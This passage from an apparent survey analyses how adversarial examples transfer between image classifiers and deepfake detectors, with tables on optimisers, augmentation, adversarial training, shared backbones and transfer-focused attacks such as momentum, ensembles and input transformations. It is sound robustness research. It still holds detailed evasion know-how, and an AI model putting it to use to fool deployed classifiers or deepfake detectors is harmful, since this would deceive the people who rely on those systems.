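Here ℓ_s is the source's loss on the example, Ψ measures how much the source's loss varies nearby, and D is the largest difference between the two models' losses in that region. If the two losses are close there, D is small, and a high loss on the source guarantees a high loss on the victim. But if ℓ_s is 10 and D is 12, the inequality guarantees nothing. Computing D also requires the victim's loss, which the attacker doesn't have. The formula gives a reason to look for examples where the source's loss is flat, but an attacker can't use it to predict which victims will be fooled.

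Other measures need only the source model. Wang and colleagues use one that compares an attack's direction with the direction in which images become less typical of their class. It may help an attacker choose between two attacks on the same source. But because it does not depend on the victim model, it would predict the same transfer from ViT-B to Inception-v4 as from ViT-B to TNT-S, while the measured PGD rates are 7.6% and 26.0% respectively.

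Predicting whether a single adversarial example will transfer is even harder. PGD examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 on 54.5% of images, so someone who knew only that both models were ResNets and always predicted success would be right only slightly more than half the time. The outcome for one image depends on how far away the victim's decision boundary is in the direction of the perturbation, and that distance can vary widely between images of the same class. An attacker who can send the victim even one query will learn more from the answer than from any comparison of the architectures.

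## How training, data and weights change transfer between models

An adversarial example can fool one network but not another with the same architecture, because their weights also depend on the random initialisation, the optimiser, the training images and any earlier training on other data. Researchers have tried to vary these factors one at a time, though several of their experiments change two at once.

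### Ten copies of one network

*TREND* compares copies of a network that differ only in their random starting weights. For each of three architectures, the researchers trained ten copies on CIFAR-10 and used each one as the source for attacks on the other nine, which gives 90 pairs. They kept only images that both copies in a pair labelled correctly. Their transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the source that also fooled the victim.

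They did this with two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam also adjusts each step based on the size of that weight's recent gradients. The table gives transfer rates in per cent, with average L2 distances in brackets for PGD and Carlini–Wagner. "BN" marks a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network.

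| Copies of | PGD | Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 89.9 (1.41) | 3.9 (0.18) | 82.9 (0.99) | 5.5 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 98.2 (1.43) | 3.1 (0.14) | 25.1 (0.27) | 3.7 |
| VGG-11, SGD | 58.6 (1.57) | 6.3 (0.30) | 95.1 (1.19) | 15.8 |
| VGG-11, Adam | 51.8 (1.45) | 1.9 (0.23) | 5.9 (0.37) | 2.2 |
| VGG-11 BN, SGD | 83.0 (1.51) | 3.4 (0.24) | 86.8 (1.04) | 5.3 |
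| VGG-11 BN, Adam | 49.1 (1.47) | 1.4 (0.20) | 8.5 (0.46) | 1.5 |

*TREND* concludes that initialisation has no significant effect, because the number of transferred examples hardly varies between pairs of copies. For PGD on the SGD-trained ResNets, it averaged 8,166 with a standard deviation of 104. This shows that it matters little which initial weights the two copies start from, but starting them from different weights still reduces transfer. An example would transfer perfectly to a model with the same final weights as its source. Retraining from new random weights lowers the PGD rate from 100% to 90% on ResNet-18 and to 59% on VGG-11. For Carlini–Wagner with κ = 0, it lowers the rate to 4% and 6%, respectively.

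HopSkipJump's examples transfer poorly between VGG and SpinalNet, but they would probably have done so even if the two models had differed only in their starting weights. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool also produce minimum-norm examples, and these rarely transfer even between two copies of VGG-11.

### SGD and Adam

The effect of the optimiser is easiest to see with PGD, whose perturbations are about the same size on every network.

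| PGD, CIFAR-10 | SGD to SGD | SGD to Adam | Adam to Adam | Adam to SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.9 | 91.6 | 98.2 | 95.3 |
| VGG-11 | 58.6 | 77.5 | 51.8 | 64.5 |
| VGG-11 BN | 83.0 | 62.1 | 49.1 | 50.4 |

On VGG-11, adversarial examples transfer better between networks trained with different optimisers than between networks trained with the same one. *TREND* reports that examples made on SGD-trained networks transfer well to Adam-trained ones, but not the other way round. On ResNet-18, PGD shows a small difference in the opposite direction.

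The claim fits the Carlini–Wagner results with κ = 30 much better. On ResNet-18, 88% of examples transferred from SGD to Adam and only 15% from Adam to SGD. But the perturbations made on Adam-trained ResNets were about a quarter as long as those made on SGD-trained ones. The Adam-trained networks probably had larger scores, so a smaller step past the decision boundary was enough to reach the same κ. Most of this asymmetry may therefore come from perturbation size.

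The VGG-11 figures for PGD have a different problem. PGD fooled the Adam-trained copies on only about 3,300 of 8,300 images, while DeepFool fooled them on nearly all, with an average L∞ change less than a third of PGD's limit. PGD must have missed many adversarial examples within that limit. Dividing by all the images instead of only PGD's successes lowers the transfer rate between these copies from 52% to 20%.

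The networks may also have differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which *TREND* lists only for SGD. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, and Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised models were better sources. It also tends to keep scores small, which would explain why κ = 30 led to longer perturbations on the SGD-trained networks. Isolating the optimiser's effect would require matching the weight decay and comparing perturbations of equal length.

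### Augmented training images

Many training recipes alter the images to make a network generalise better. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and Cutout blanks out a patch. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports how often adversarial examples made on models trained in these ways fool four victim models. The success rates below are in per cent at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and a larger τ means stronger augmentation.

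| Training of the source | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9 | 71.4 | 80.1 | 93.0 |
| Mixup, τ = 1 | 57.1 | 49.1 | 59.2 | 74.0 |
| Mixup, τ = 5 | 31.3 | 27.6 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| CutMix, τ = 1 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 45.6 | 62.8 |
| CutMix, τ = 5 | 19.5 | 15.7 | 18.7 | 22.6 |

The strongest CutMix setting cuts the rate by about three quarters on every victim, and a larger budget doesn't make up for this. Examples from the CutMix source fool ResNet-50 on 29.4% of images at 16/255, while examples from the standard source fool it on 54.3% at 4/255. Cutout with τ = 1 makes little difference at 4/255, where the rate on ResNet-50 is 51.5%. Mixing images therefore seems to harm transfer more than hiding part of one.

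An attacker who picks a source model for its high clean accuracy could therefore choose badly, because augmentation often raises accuracy. Differences in augmentation can also distort a comparison of architectures if the networks were trained differently.

### Depth, width and numerical precision

Small networks can be good sources for attacks on much larger ones. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tests adversarial examples made on small ImageNet networks, with a budget of 16/255, against larger networks, including one from each source's own family. The table covers undefended networks and gives accuracies in per cent.

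| Source and larger victim | Parameters, in millions | Victim's clean accuracy | Accuracy on this source's examples | Accuracy on the other three sources' examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 | 8.1 to 20.2 | 74.8 | 8.5 | 15.1–34.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 | 5.3 to 66.7 | 76.2 | 14.4 | 26.0–41.8 |
| ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base | 5.7 to 86.6 | 83.8 | 33.9 | 43.9–60.4 |
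| MobileNetV2 to MobileNetV3-Large | 3.5 to 5.5 | 73.1 | 21.3 | 5.4–26.3 |

In three families, the small model is the best of the four sources for attacking the large one, even when the large one has 12 or 15 times as many parameters. The exception is MobileNetV3-Large, which examples made on EfficientNet-B0 fool far more often than examples made on MobileNetV2 do. Awad and colleagues point out that MobileNetV3 uses parts of EfficientNet's design. These pairs don't separate the effect of depth from that of width, since EfficientNet-B7, for example, is both deeper and wider than B0. Without a source of the victim's size, they also don't show how much the size difference reduces transfer.

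Phones and other small devices often run quantised networks, which store numbers with fewer bits. A 2-bit weight, for example, can take only four values. *TREND* applied quantisation separately to the weights, the activations (the values passed between layers) and the input image. Quantising the weights or activations had no consistent effect on transfer across data sets and architectures.

Quantising the input to one or two bits made victim models much harder to fool, because rounding removes the perturbation from most pixels before the input reaches the network. If brightness is spread evenly over 256 levels, a change of 8 levels moves only about 3% of pixels to a different value at 1 bit, 9% at 2 bits and 47% at 4 bits. Transfer in the other direction, from 2-bit sources to other models, was far easier. But 1-bit inputs also lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 93.3% to 78.3%, while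 1-bit weights lowered it only to 91.5%.

Quantisation may also change the scale of a network's scores, which would change the effect of κ. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) reduces this problem by trying five values of κ on each source and keeping the best result, although the perturbations may still differ in size.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) uses direct attacks including JSMA, FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and Boundary Attack. It concludes that quantised networks generally require larger distortions. If their decision boundaries do lie further from the inputs, minimum-norm examples should transfer more easily from a quantised network to a full-precision one than the reverse, but direct attacks can't test this prediction.

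### Adversarially trained sources

Written as a formula, adversarial training is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights. The inner maximisation is an attack on the network in its current state, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. Awad and colleagues used free adversarial training, a form that takes less computation. It repeats each batch of images four times, and each backward pass gives the gradients for updating both the weights and the perturbation.

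They trained 36 architectures this way with ε = 2/255 and downloaded standard weights for the same architectures. They tested transfer from the four small sources to eight larger victims, using both sets of weights for each model. The attack averages the gradient over 20 copies of an image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness, and adds momentum from earlier steps. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on 2,000 images.

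| Source | Standard victims (78.3% clean) | Adversarially trained victims (64.3% clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Awad and colleagues consider the 13.2% the most striking result and conclude that adversarial training creates a shared vulnerability. But the two groups of victims start from different clean accuracies. Attacks from adversarially trained sources lower accuracy by 52 percentage points on standard victims and 51 on defended ones. Attacks from standard sources lower it by 45 points on standard victims but only 16 on defended ones. The main difference is therefore that defended victims resist attacks from standard sources but not those from adversarially trained sources.

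The defended victim models were not robust at the perturbation budget used in the transfer tests. A direct PGD attack at 5/255 reduced the adversarially trained DenseNet-201 to less than 10% accuracy, and the transfer tests allowed perturbations more than three times as large.

Splitting the same results by architecture shows where adversarial training of the source helps most. The numbers are again the victims' accuracies, averaged over all pairs of each kind.

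| Source to victim | Standard to standard | Trained to standard | Standard to trained | Trained to trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to CNN | 27.3 | 22.2 | 46.7 | 9.0 |
| CNN to ViT | 52.4 | 34.7 | 54.9 | 19.3 |
| ViT to CNN | 41.1 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 23.8 |
| ViT to ViT | 33.9 | 39.5 | 48.3 | 6.9 |

Adversarially training the source CNNs makes their attacks about 18 points more effective against a standard ViT. This helps an attacker because attacks from CNNs otherwise transfer poorly to transformers. In the last row, which comes from a single source and victim architecture, the standard source does better against the standard victim.

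The same exception appears within other families. Adversarial examples made on a standard DenseNet-121 leave a standard DenseNet-201 with 8.5% accuracy, while those made on an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 leave it with 12.0%. For EfficientNet-B7, the figures are 14.4% and 22.9%. MobileNet is the only family in which the adversarially trained source lowers accuracy more than the standard one. A standard source is therefore probably better for an attacker who knows the victim's family and expects no defence, and an adversarially trained source is probably better for one who knows neither the family nor whether the victim is defended.

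To explain the results, Awad and colleagues compared which parts of an image influenced each network, using integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along the path from a black image to the real one. On a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that other networks also depend on the large, recognisable parts, so perturbations aimed at them transfer more widely.

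The account is plausible, but it rests on a few illustrative heatmaps, with no test of whether attacks transfer better between networks with more similar heatmaps. Smoother gradients could also explain why attacks from these sources transfer well, as Demontis and colleagues found for regularised models.

The training recipes differed too. The researchers adversarially trained the CNNs without data augmentation, but the standard weights they downloaded may have been trained with it. Mixup and CutMix can make a network a much worse source for transfer attacks, so part of the apparent benefit of adversarial training might come from leaving them out. Retraining the standard networks with the same recipe, but without the adversarial perturbations, would show whether it does.

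### How robust should the source be?

Earlier work also found that some adversarial training makes a model a better source, but found that too much makes it worse. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) trained ResNet-50 sources to different levels of robustness and tested their adversarial examples at 16/256. Transfer to standard victims improved as the source became more robust, up to a point, and then declined. The paper suggests that stronger adversarial training gradually removes small features that standard networks still rely on, so the source's gradients no longer point to them.

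This fits the exception within families. Two standard DenseNets probably share many small, fragile features, and adversarial training removes some of them from the source. Networks from different families share fewer of these features, so losing them reduces transfer less.

Awad and colleagues' results fit this pattern but can't confirm the decline, because the study used only one training budget, 2/255, which is an eighth of the attack's budget. The best level of robustness for the source may also depend on the victim. A defended victim has lost many of the same fragile features as a defended source, so attacks from a more robust source might transfer to it better. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly found that two models had similar sensitivities only when both had been adversarially trained.

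### Networks built on the same backbone

To build an image classifier, companies usually download a backbone, a network that someone else has trained on a large image collection. They then add a new classifier and train it on their own images. An attacker can often download the same backbone.

The chain rule shows why this helps. If the backbone B turns an image x into features z = B(x), and the victim's classifier uses those features, then

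$$\nabla_x \ell_v = J_B(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z \ell_v$$

where J_B is the backbone's Jacobian. A source with an unchanged copy of B has the same J_B and differs only in the second factor. Pixel changes that strongly affect the features will therefore tend to affect both models. If the victim's owner also retrains the backbone, J_B changes and the advantage shrinks.

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 352 models built from 21 backbones. The researchers tuned the models on four data sets, training either all the weights or only the new classifier, which had one or three layers. They then attacked each model with adversarial examples made on other models from the same backbone. The pairs of source and victim, about 20,000 in total, represent attackers who know different amounts about the victim.

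Transfer fell most when the attacker did not know whether the owner had retrained the whole network. Not knowing the data set reduced it less, and not knowing the number of classifier layers reduced it least. Transferred attacks worked almost as well as direct ones when the owner had trained only the new classifier. They worked much less well when the owner had retrained all the weights, and knowing more about the training then helped the attacker very little.

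Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only the backbone. It runs PGD within the usual L∞ limit, but instead of raising a classifier's loss it pushes the image's features away from their original direction:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ 1-\cos\big(B(x+\delta),\,B(x)\big)$$

The backbone attack worked better than almost all the attacks that used a tuned source, because it doesn't depend on any classifier. Attacks that use a tuned source design the perturbation to fool that source's classifier, which may have learned different classes from the target's.

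They conclude that knowing the backbone's weights is at least as useful as knowing everything about the victim's training but not the victim's weights. However, in the second case, the attacker's source models started from the same backbone as the victims and differed only in the batch size used for tuning. That attacker also knew the backbone, so the experiment compares two ways of using it.

The claim that the backbone attack beats strong black-box attacks needs a similar qualification. Arakelyan and colleagues compared it with Square Attack at 10 queries per image, though they write that such attacks need between 1,000 and 100,000.

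Their transfer rates also count images that the victim already misclassified. On CIFAR-100, the average rate was 99% for an AlexNet backbone trained to colour black-and-white photographs, and 64% for one trained to group similar images. The first rate may be higher because that backbone produced inaccurate classifiers. Depth mattered much less than the choice of pretraining task. With SimCLR pretraining, the rate on CIFAR-10 was 52% for ResNet-50 and 55% for ResNet-101.

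### Sixty deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector labels a picture of a face as real or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures (three CNNs and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet and face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth combined them all.

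The researchers tried to make 2,000 manipulated images pass as real, with a budget of 8/255. They used two attacks on every detector and tested the results on the other 59, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs per attack:

- AutoAttack, with three of its four attacks, because one needs at least three classes.
- A Carlini–Wagner-style attack that averages the loss over slightly rotated, shifted, resized and noisy copies of the image. Its name is CW–EOT, for "expectation over transformation".

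Both succeeded on more than 99.7% of images when run directly. In this study, "backbone" means only the architecture, not a particular set of downloaded weights.

Mamede and colleagues isolated each factor by comparing source-victim pairs that matched in the other respects. To measure the effect of shared architecture, for example, they fixed the pretraining and training images of both models, then compared pairs with the same architecture to pairs with different ones. They counted only images that the victim had originally recognised as manipulated. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

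| Source and victim share | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 (18.9–25.8) | 13.5 (9.7–17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6–11.2) | 21.3 (16.4–26.1) |
| Training images | 3.2 (1.7–4.7) | 19.0 (14.6–23.5) |
| Broad family, CNN or transformer | 3.7 (1.7–5.8) | 7.1 (4.4–9.9) |

AutoAttack transfers best between detectors with the same architecture, while CW–EOT benefits more from shared pretraining and training images. This pattern held when the researchers left out any one architecture or training set. They suggest that networks with the same architecture respond similarly to local changes, that networks trained on shared data learn overlapping features, and that the two attacks exploit these similarities to different degrees.

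They did not measure gradients or features, so this explanation is still a guess. CW–EOT's perturbations have to survive small shifts and rotations, which may stop them from relying on how one architecture handles exact pixel positions. But CW–EOT also uses a different loss and requires a margin past the decision boundary, and any of these differences could be responsible. Running CW–EOT without the transformations would be a good first test.

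The pretraining comparison is also slightly confounded, because detectors pretrained on faces used a different optimiser setting and input scaling from most of those pretrained on ImageNet. Each detector was trained only once, and many were mediocre on the full mixture of manipulations. Their average AUC, the chance of ranking a random manipulated image above a random real one, was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

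Neither attack showed a reliable difference between transfer from transformers to CNNs and transfer in the opposite direction. This is further evidence that transformers are not generally better source models, although they were in some earlier experiments.

### Why there is no single transfer rate

The better source model can depend on the attack. On the deepfake averages, a source with the victim's architecture but different pretraining works better for AutoAttack, while one with the victim's pretraining but a different architecture works better for CW–EOT. Ranking sources once and reusing the ranking for every attack can therefore give the wrong answer.

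A victim's transfer rate varies just as much with the source model. Under the same attack, Awad and colleagues' adversarially trained DenseNet-201 kept 46.6% accuracy on examples from a standard DenseNet-121, but only 6.9% on examples from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121.

An attack's transfer rate also depends on which pairs of models are tested. AutoAttack's examples transferred almost perfectly between VGG and SpinalNet in Smagulova and colleagues' experiment, but its average over the pairs of deepfake detectors was 7.2%, compared with 19.5% for CW–EOT. If the 60 detectors had all shared one architecture, both averages would probably have been higher, and AutoAttack's would have risen more.

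Average success rates can also understate the risk from an attacker who has many source models. Mamede and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if an example from any of the other 59 detectors fooled the victim. By this measure, AutoAttack's success rate rose from 7.2% to 91.9%. Much of that increase comes from the number of tries, since 59 independent attempts with a 7.2% chance each would succeed at least once about 99% of the time.

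A stricter test excluded sources that had the victim's architecture or whose training set contained all of the victim's manipulated images. This left 30 or 40 sources per victim. AutoAttack succeeded on 29.7% of images and CW–EOT on 62.6%. These are upper limits, because the attacker would have to try many versions of each image and learn which one worked. But a detector's owner who tested only one unrelated source could easily measure a success rate below 10% and miss most of the images that another source would get past the detector.

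## Attacks designed to transfer

An attacker can improve transfer by changing the attack itself as well as by choosing a better source model. Many attacks do this with a small change to the update that I-FGSM and PGD repeat at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(g_t)\big), \qquad g_t=\nabla_x L_s(x_t,y)$$

Here α is the step size, L_s is the source model's loss, and Π_ε limits each pixel's total change to ε. The gradient g_t reflects both patterns that other models share and features specific to the source's weights. Attacks designed to transfer replace g_t with a direction that depends less on those specific features.

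Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than a hundred such attacks and compare them under the same conditions. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet images on a ResNet-50, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. They then tested these examples on seven other undefended networks, including four transformers, and on five defences. An example counts as a success if the victim mislabels it.

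### Momentum

MI-FGSM, the momentum version of I-FGSM, adds each new gradient to a running total and steps in the direction of the total's signs:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}$$

The division stops a single large gradient from dominating the total, and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Suppose that one pixel's rescaled gradients in three steps are 3, −1 and 2. I-FGSM raises the pixel, lowers it and raises it again. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so MI-FGSM raises it at every step. The negative gradient may come from a small irregularity in the source's loss that the victim's loss doesn't have, and momentum keeps the attack from following it.

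Momentum raised I-FGSM's success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on ViT. Part of this gain may come from larger perturbations, since fewer of a pixel's steps cancel out with momentum. FGSM, which takes only one step, also beat I-FGSM on all twelve victim models. "Skip Connections Matter" reported about equal results for FGSM and PGD at this budget with a ResNet-152 source, so the ranking may depend on the step size as well as ε.

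Other attacks average the gradient over random points near the current image. VMI-FGSM takes the average gradient nearby, subtracts the gradient at the current point, and adds the difference to the current gradient, so the sum is the average nearby. If the source model's loss has a narrow peak at one point, the neighbouring gradients won't all lead to it. A broad, flat region of high loss is more likely to exist on another model too, because a small difference between the two models would not move the example out of it. VMI-FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 70.8% of images and ViT on 31.9%. MEF, which searches explicitly for flat regions, reached 95.3% and 68.4%.

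### Random changes to the input

Another group of attacks alters the image before computing the gradient. If T₁ to T_N are random changes, such as resizing, shifting or rotating, the attack uses

$$g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L_s\big(T_i(x_t),\,y\big)$$

A network that first shifts its input behaves like a slightly different network. The average therefore approximates an attack on many related source models, although the attacker has only one. A perturbation that depends on the exact position of a few pixels fails under most of the changes and contributes little to the average.

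DIM, the earliest attack in this group, randomly resizes the image and pads its edges. It fooled VGG-16 on 71.0% of images and ViT on 27.5%. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them, which raised the rates to 96.8% and 54.3%. OPS combines random transformations with random perturbations. It had the highest average in the benchmark, fooling VGG-16 on 98.8% of images and ViT on 90.6%.

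These attacks can need far more computation than MI-FGSM, because each of the N altered images requires its own gradient. The benchmark fixes the number of steps at ten but not the number of gradients per step, and Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report the extra computation. OPS's lead therefore doesn't show that it would win if every attack had the same computing time.

### Losses on internal features

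Attacks can also replace the ordinary loss, which depends on the network's final scores. Feature attacks instead try to change the activations in the network's middle layers, because those activations respond to simpler patterns that different networks are more likely to share. For example, the backbone attack that Arakelyan and colleagues tested moves an image's features away from their original direction without using a classifier.

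A widely imitated version, FIA, minimises a weighted sum of the features in one layer:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_k w_k\, F_k(x+\delta)$$

F_k is a feature's activation, and w_k measures how much that feature supports the correct class. FIA computes each weight by averaging gradients over many copies of the image with random pixels masked. A feature that matters in only a few copies gets a small weight, so the features with large weights should mainly be those that belong to the object.

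Changing the loss doesn't always help. FIA averaged 38.6% over all the models tested, about the same as MI-FGSM with the ordinary loss (38.3%), and six of the 17 feature attacks did worse than MI-FGSM. The choice of weights seems to matter most. BFA, the best of the group, averaged 71.6%. Its weights are meant to separate features specific to the source from those that other models are likely to use.

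### Several source models at once

An ensemble attack averages the losses, scores or probabilities of several source models and follows the gradient of that average. Changes that work on all the models affect the average more than changes that fool only one.

The linear picture from earlier shows how much this can help. Suppose that every pair of models, including the victim, has gradient alignment ρ, and the attacker averages K source gradients of equal length. The alignment of the average with the victim's gradient is then

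$$\rho_K = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}$$

| Source models | ρ = 0.1 | Step needed, relative to the victim's boundary distance | ρ = 0.4 | Step needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 5.7 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 1.6 |

The first few source models bring most of the benefit. Adding more never makes the alignment perfect, because the victim model has peculiarities that the sources don't share. Models from the same family are more alike than models from different families, so when the victim is a transformer, adding a second VGG to the first would help less than the formula suggests.

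In the benchmark, a plain ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 fooled the four transformers on 54% of images on average, compared with 23% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. The results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that weighting the models adaptively works better than weighting them equally. The four adaptive attacks they cite averaged between 40% and 55% on the transformers, so the best of them was within a point of the plain ensemble. MBA did much better, at 71%. It draws many variants of the source model from an estimated distribution over the model's weights, so it gets a large ensemble from a single round of fine-tuning.

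JSMA could use the same idea by averaging the derivatives of several source models before building its saliency map, which would make it less likely to pick pixels that matter to only one model. The benchmark limits every attack by L∞ distance, so it can't measure how much this would help.

### The best attacks, and what defences change

Of the remaining two groups in the benchmark, one changes the source model and the other trains a second network to produce the perturbations. The first includes the Skip Gradient Method and DRA, which fine-tunes the source model so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely. The table shows the attack with the highest published average in each group, plus I-FGSM and MI-FGSM for comparison. DiffPure is a defence that uses an image-generating diffusion model to clean the input before it is classified.

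| Attack | What it changes | Four transformers | Adversarially trained model | DiffPure | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | – | 12.3 | 39.7 | 8.7 | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 22.8 | 40.6 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| MEF | Gradient | 81.6 | 47.6 | 44.3 | 77.5 |
| OPS | Input | 94.8 | 60.9 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
| BFA | Loss | 73.5 | 44.6 | 26.0 | 71.6 |
| DRA | Source model | 82.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 86.4 |
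| MBA | Ensemble | 71.0 | 48.6 | 24.8 | 74.1 |
| LTP | Trained generator | 78.9 | 41.1 | 26.0 | 75.1 |

The published averages include results on the models used to make the examples. For most attacks this adds one near-perfect result out of 13, but for MBA it adds four. The transformer column avoids this problem.

MEF and DRA are almost equal on the transformers, but DRA fools the adversarially trained model on 71% of images and MEF on 48%. A defence can also reverse the order of two attacks. TIM, which blurs the gradient, does worse than MI-FGSM on three of the four transformers but fools DiffPure on 32.3% of images, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM. This is probably because blurring produces coarser perturbations, which are harder for a cleaning step to remove. Because of such differences, Wang and colleagues warn that success on standard models may not carry over to defended ones.

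The figures for the adversarially trained model are also less impressive than they look. Its error is 38% to 40% even under the weakest attacks, so it probably mislabels about that many images without an attack. If so, MEF added only about 8 points to its error, whereas on VGG-16 it added at least 59 points more than I-FGSM did.

The benchmark also casts doubt on some claims of progress. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged only 36.3% and 39.9%, although both appeared after VMI-FGSM, which averaged 52.7%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers test a new attack against weak baselines or attacks from a different group. They also advise against ranking attacks across groups, since an attacker can combine momentum, altered inputs and several sources in one attack.

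Targeted transfer is much harder, even with 300 steps instead of ten. Everywhere Attack, which was designed for it, reached the target class on 64.2% of images on VGG-16, 23.0% on ViT and 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. In Wang and colleagues' results, L2T, which learns a sequence of image transformations and was designed for untargeted attacks, did better on every undefended victim, with 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. They nevertheless call Everywhere Attack the best of its group.

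OPS's targeted result looks odd. The attack reached the target class for 45.2% of images on the adversarially trained model but only 19.7% on VGG-16, which is normally much easier to fool. This run needs repeating before it can be used as evidence that targeted attacks transfer to defended models.

### RobustBlack and stronger defences

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested black-box attacks against defences that performed well on RobustBench, a public ranking of models by accuracy under white-box attack. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the budget in the 2026 benchmark. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's label, so mistakes the model already made on unaltered images did not raise the success rate.

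On an undefended ResNet-50, the transfer attack LGV succeeded on 90% of images. LGV trains the source model further, saves several versions of it along the way, and attacks them in turn. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of LGV and four other attacks against defended models. AutoAttack, which uses the victim's own weights, gives an idea of how many adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget.

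| Attack | Uses | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | Swin-L, with stronger defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Source model | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| LGV | Source model | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| TREMBA | Source models and queries | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Square Attack | Queries | 16.1 | 8.7 |
| AutoAttack | Victim's weights | 43.8 | 26.0 |

AutoAttack fooled the ResNet-50 on 44% of images, while no attack that relied only on a source model exceeded 3%. Attacks on ordinary source models miss most of the adversarial examples that exist, so a test with transfer attacks alone would greatly overstate these models' robustness.

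Even with a larger perturbation of 16/255, only Square Attack, TREMBA and the label-only SignFlip succeeded on more than 20% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. More computation hardly helped. In one test at a larger budget, running LGV for five times as many steps raised its success rate only from 15.2% to 16.4%.

The defence that ranked second on RobustBench was unexpectedly weak against transfer attacks. It combines an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one, and several attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model is responsible, because the attacks were generated on similar ordinary models. A defence that mixes different kinds of model can therefore do well against AutoAttack and still be vulnerable to transfer attacks.

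Adversarially trained source models raised success against defended models by about 6 points on average, but lowered it by 35 points against an undefended ResNet-50. Awad and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarially trained sources also did better against standard victims. They used a budget four times as large and trained their sources against weaker attacks, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

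The largest reported gain was for BASES, an attack that adjusts the weights of an ensemble using the victim model's outputs. Its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6% when the source models were adversarially trained. One of these sources was Swin-B, a smaller network with the same design and defence as Swin-L, so an attacker without a source model this similar to the victim should expect a smaller gain.

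### Starting HopSkipJump from a transferred example

An attacker who can query the victim can combine transfer with queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al.), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, calls attacks that do this "hybrid". Some use a source model to make the queries more useful, and others use the victim's answers to improve the source model.

For a targeted attack, HopSkipJump usually starts from an unrelated photograph of the target class. A transferred example that fools the victim model is a starting point much closer to the original image, and checking whether it works takes one query.

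We can estimate the benefit of starting HopSkipJump from a transferred example by using its published distances on the ImageNet ResNet. On a 224×224 colour image, a perturbation within 16/255 has an L2 length of at most 24.3. A targeted attack that started from such an example would already be closer to the original than HopSkipJump usually is after 5,000 queries, when its median distance is 38.79. An untargeted attack would save fewer than 1,000 queries, because it normally starts from random noise and its median distance is 9.75 after 1,000 queries. These savings are estimated rather than measured, and the number of queries still needed depends on the shape of the boundary near the new starting point.

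The images on which transfer works may be the ones that are easy for HopSkipJump anyway. A fair comparison would run the attack with and without a transferred starting point on the same images, including those where the transferred example failed and the attack fell back on its usual start.

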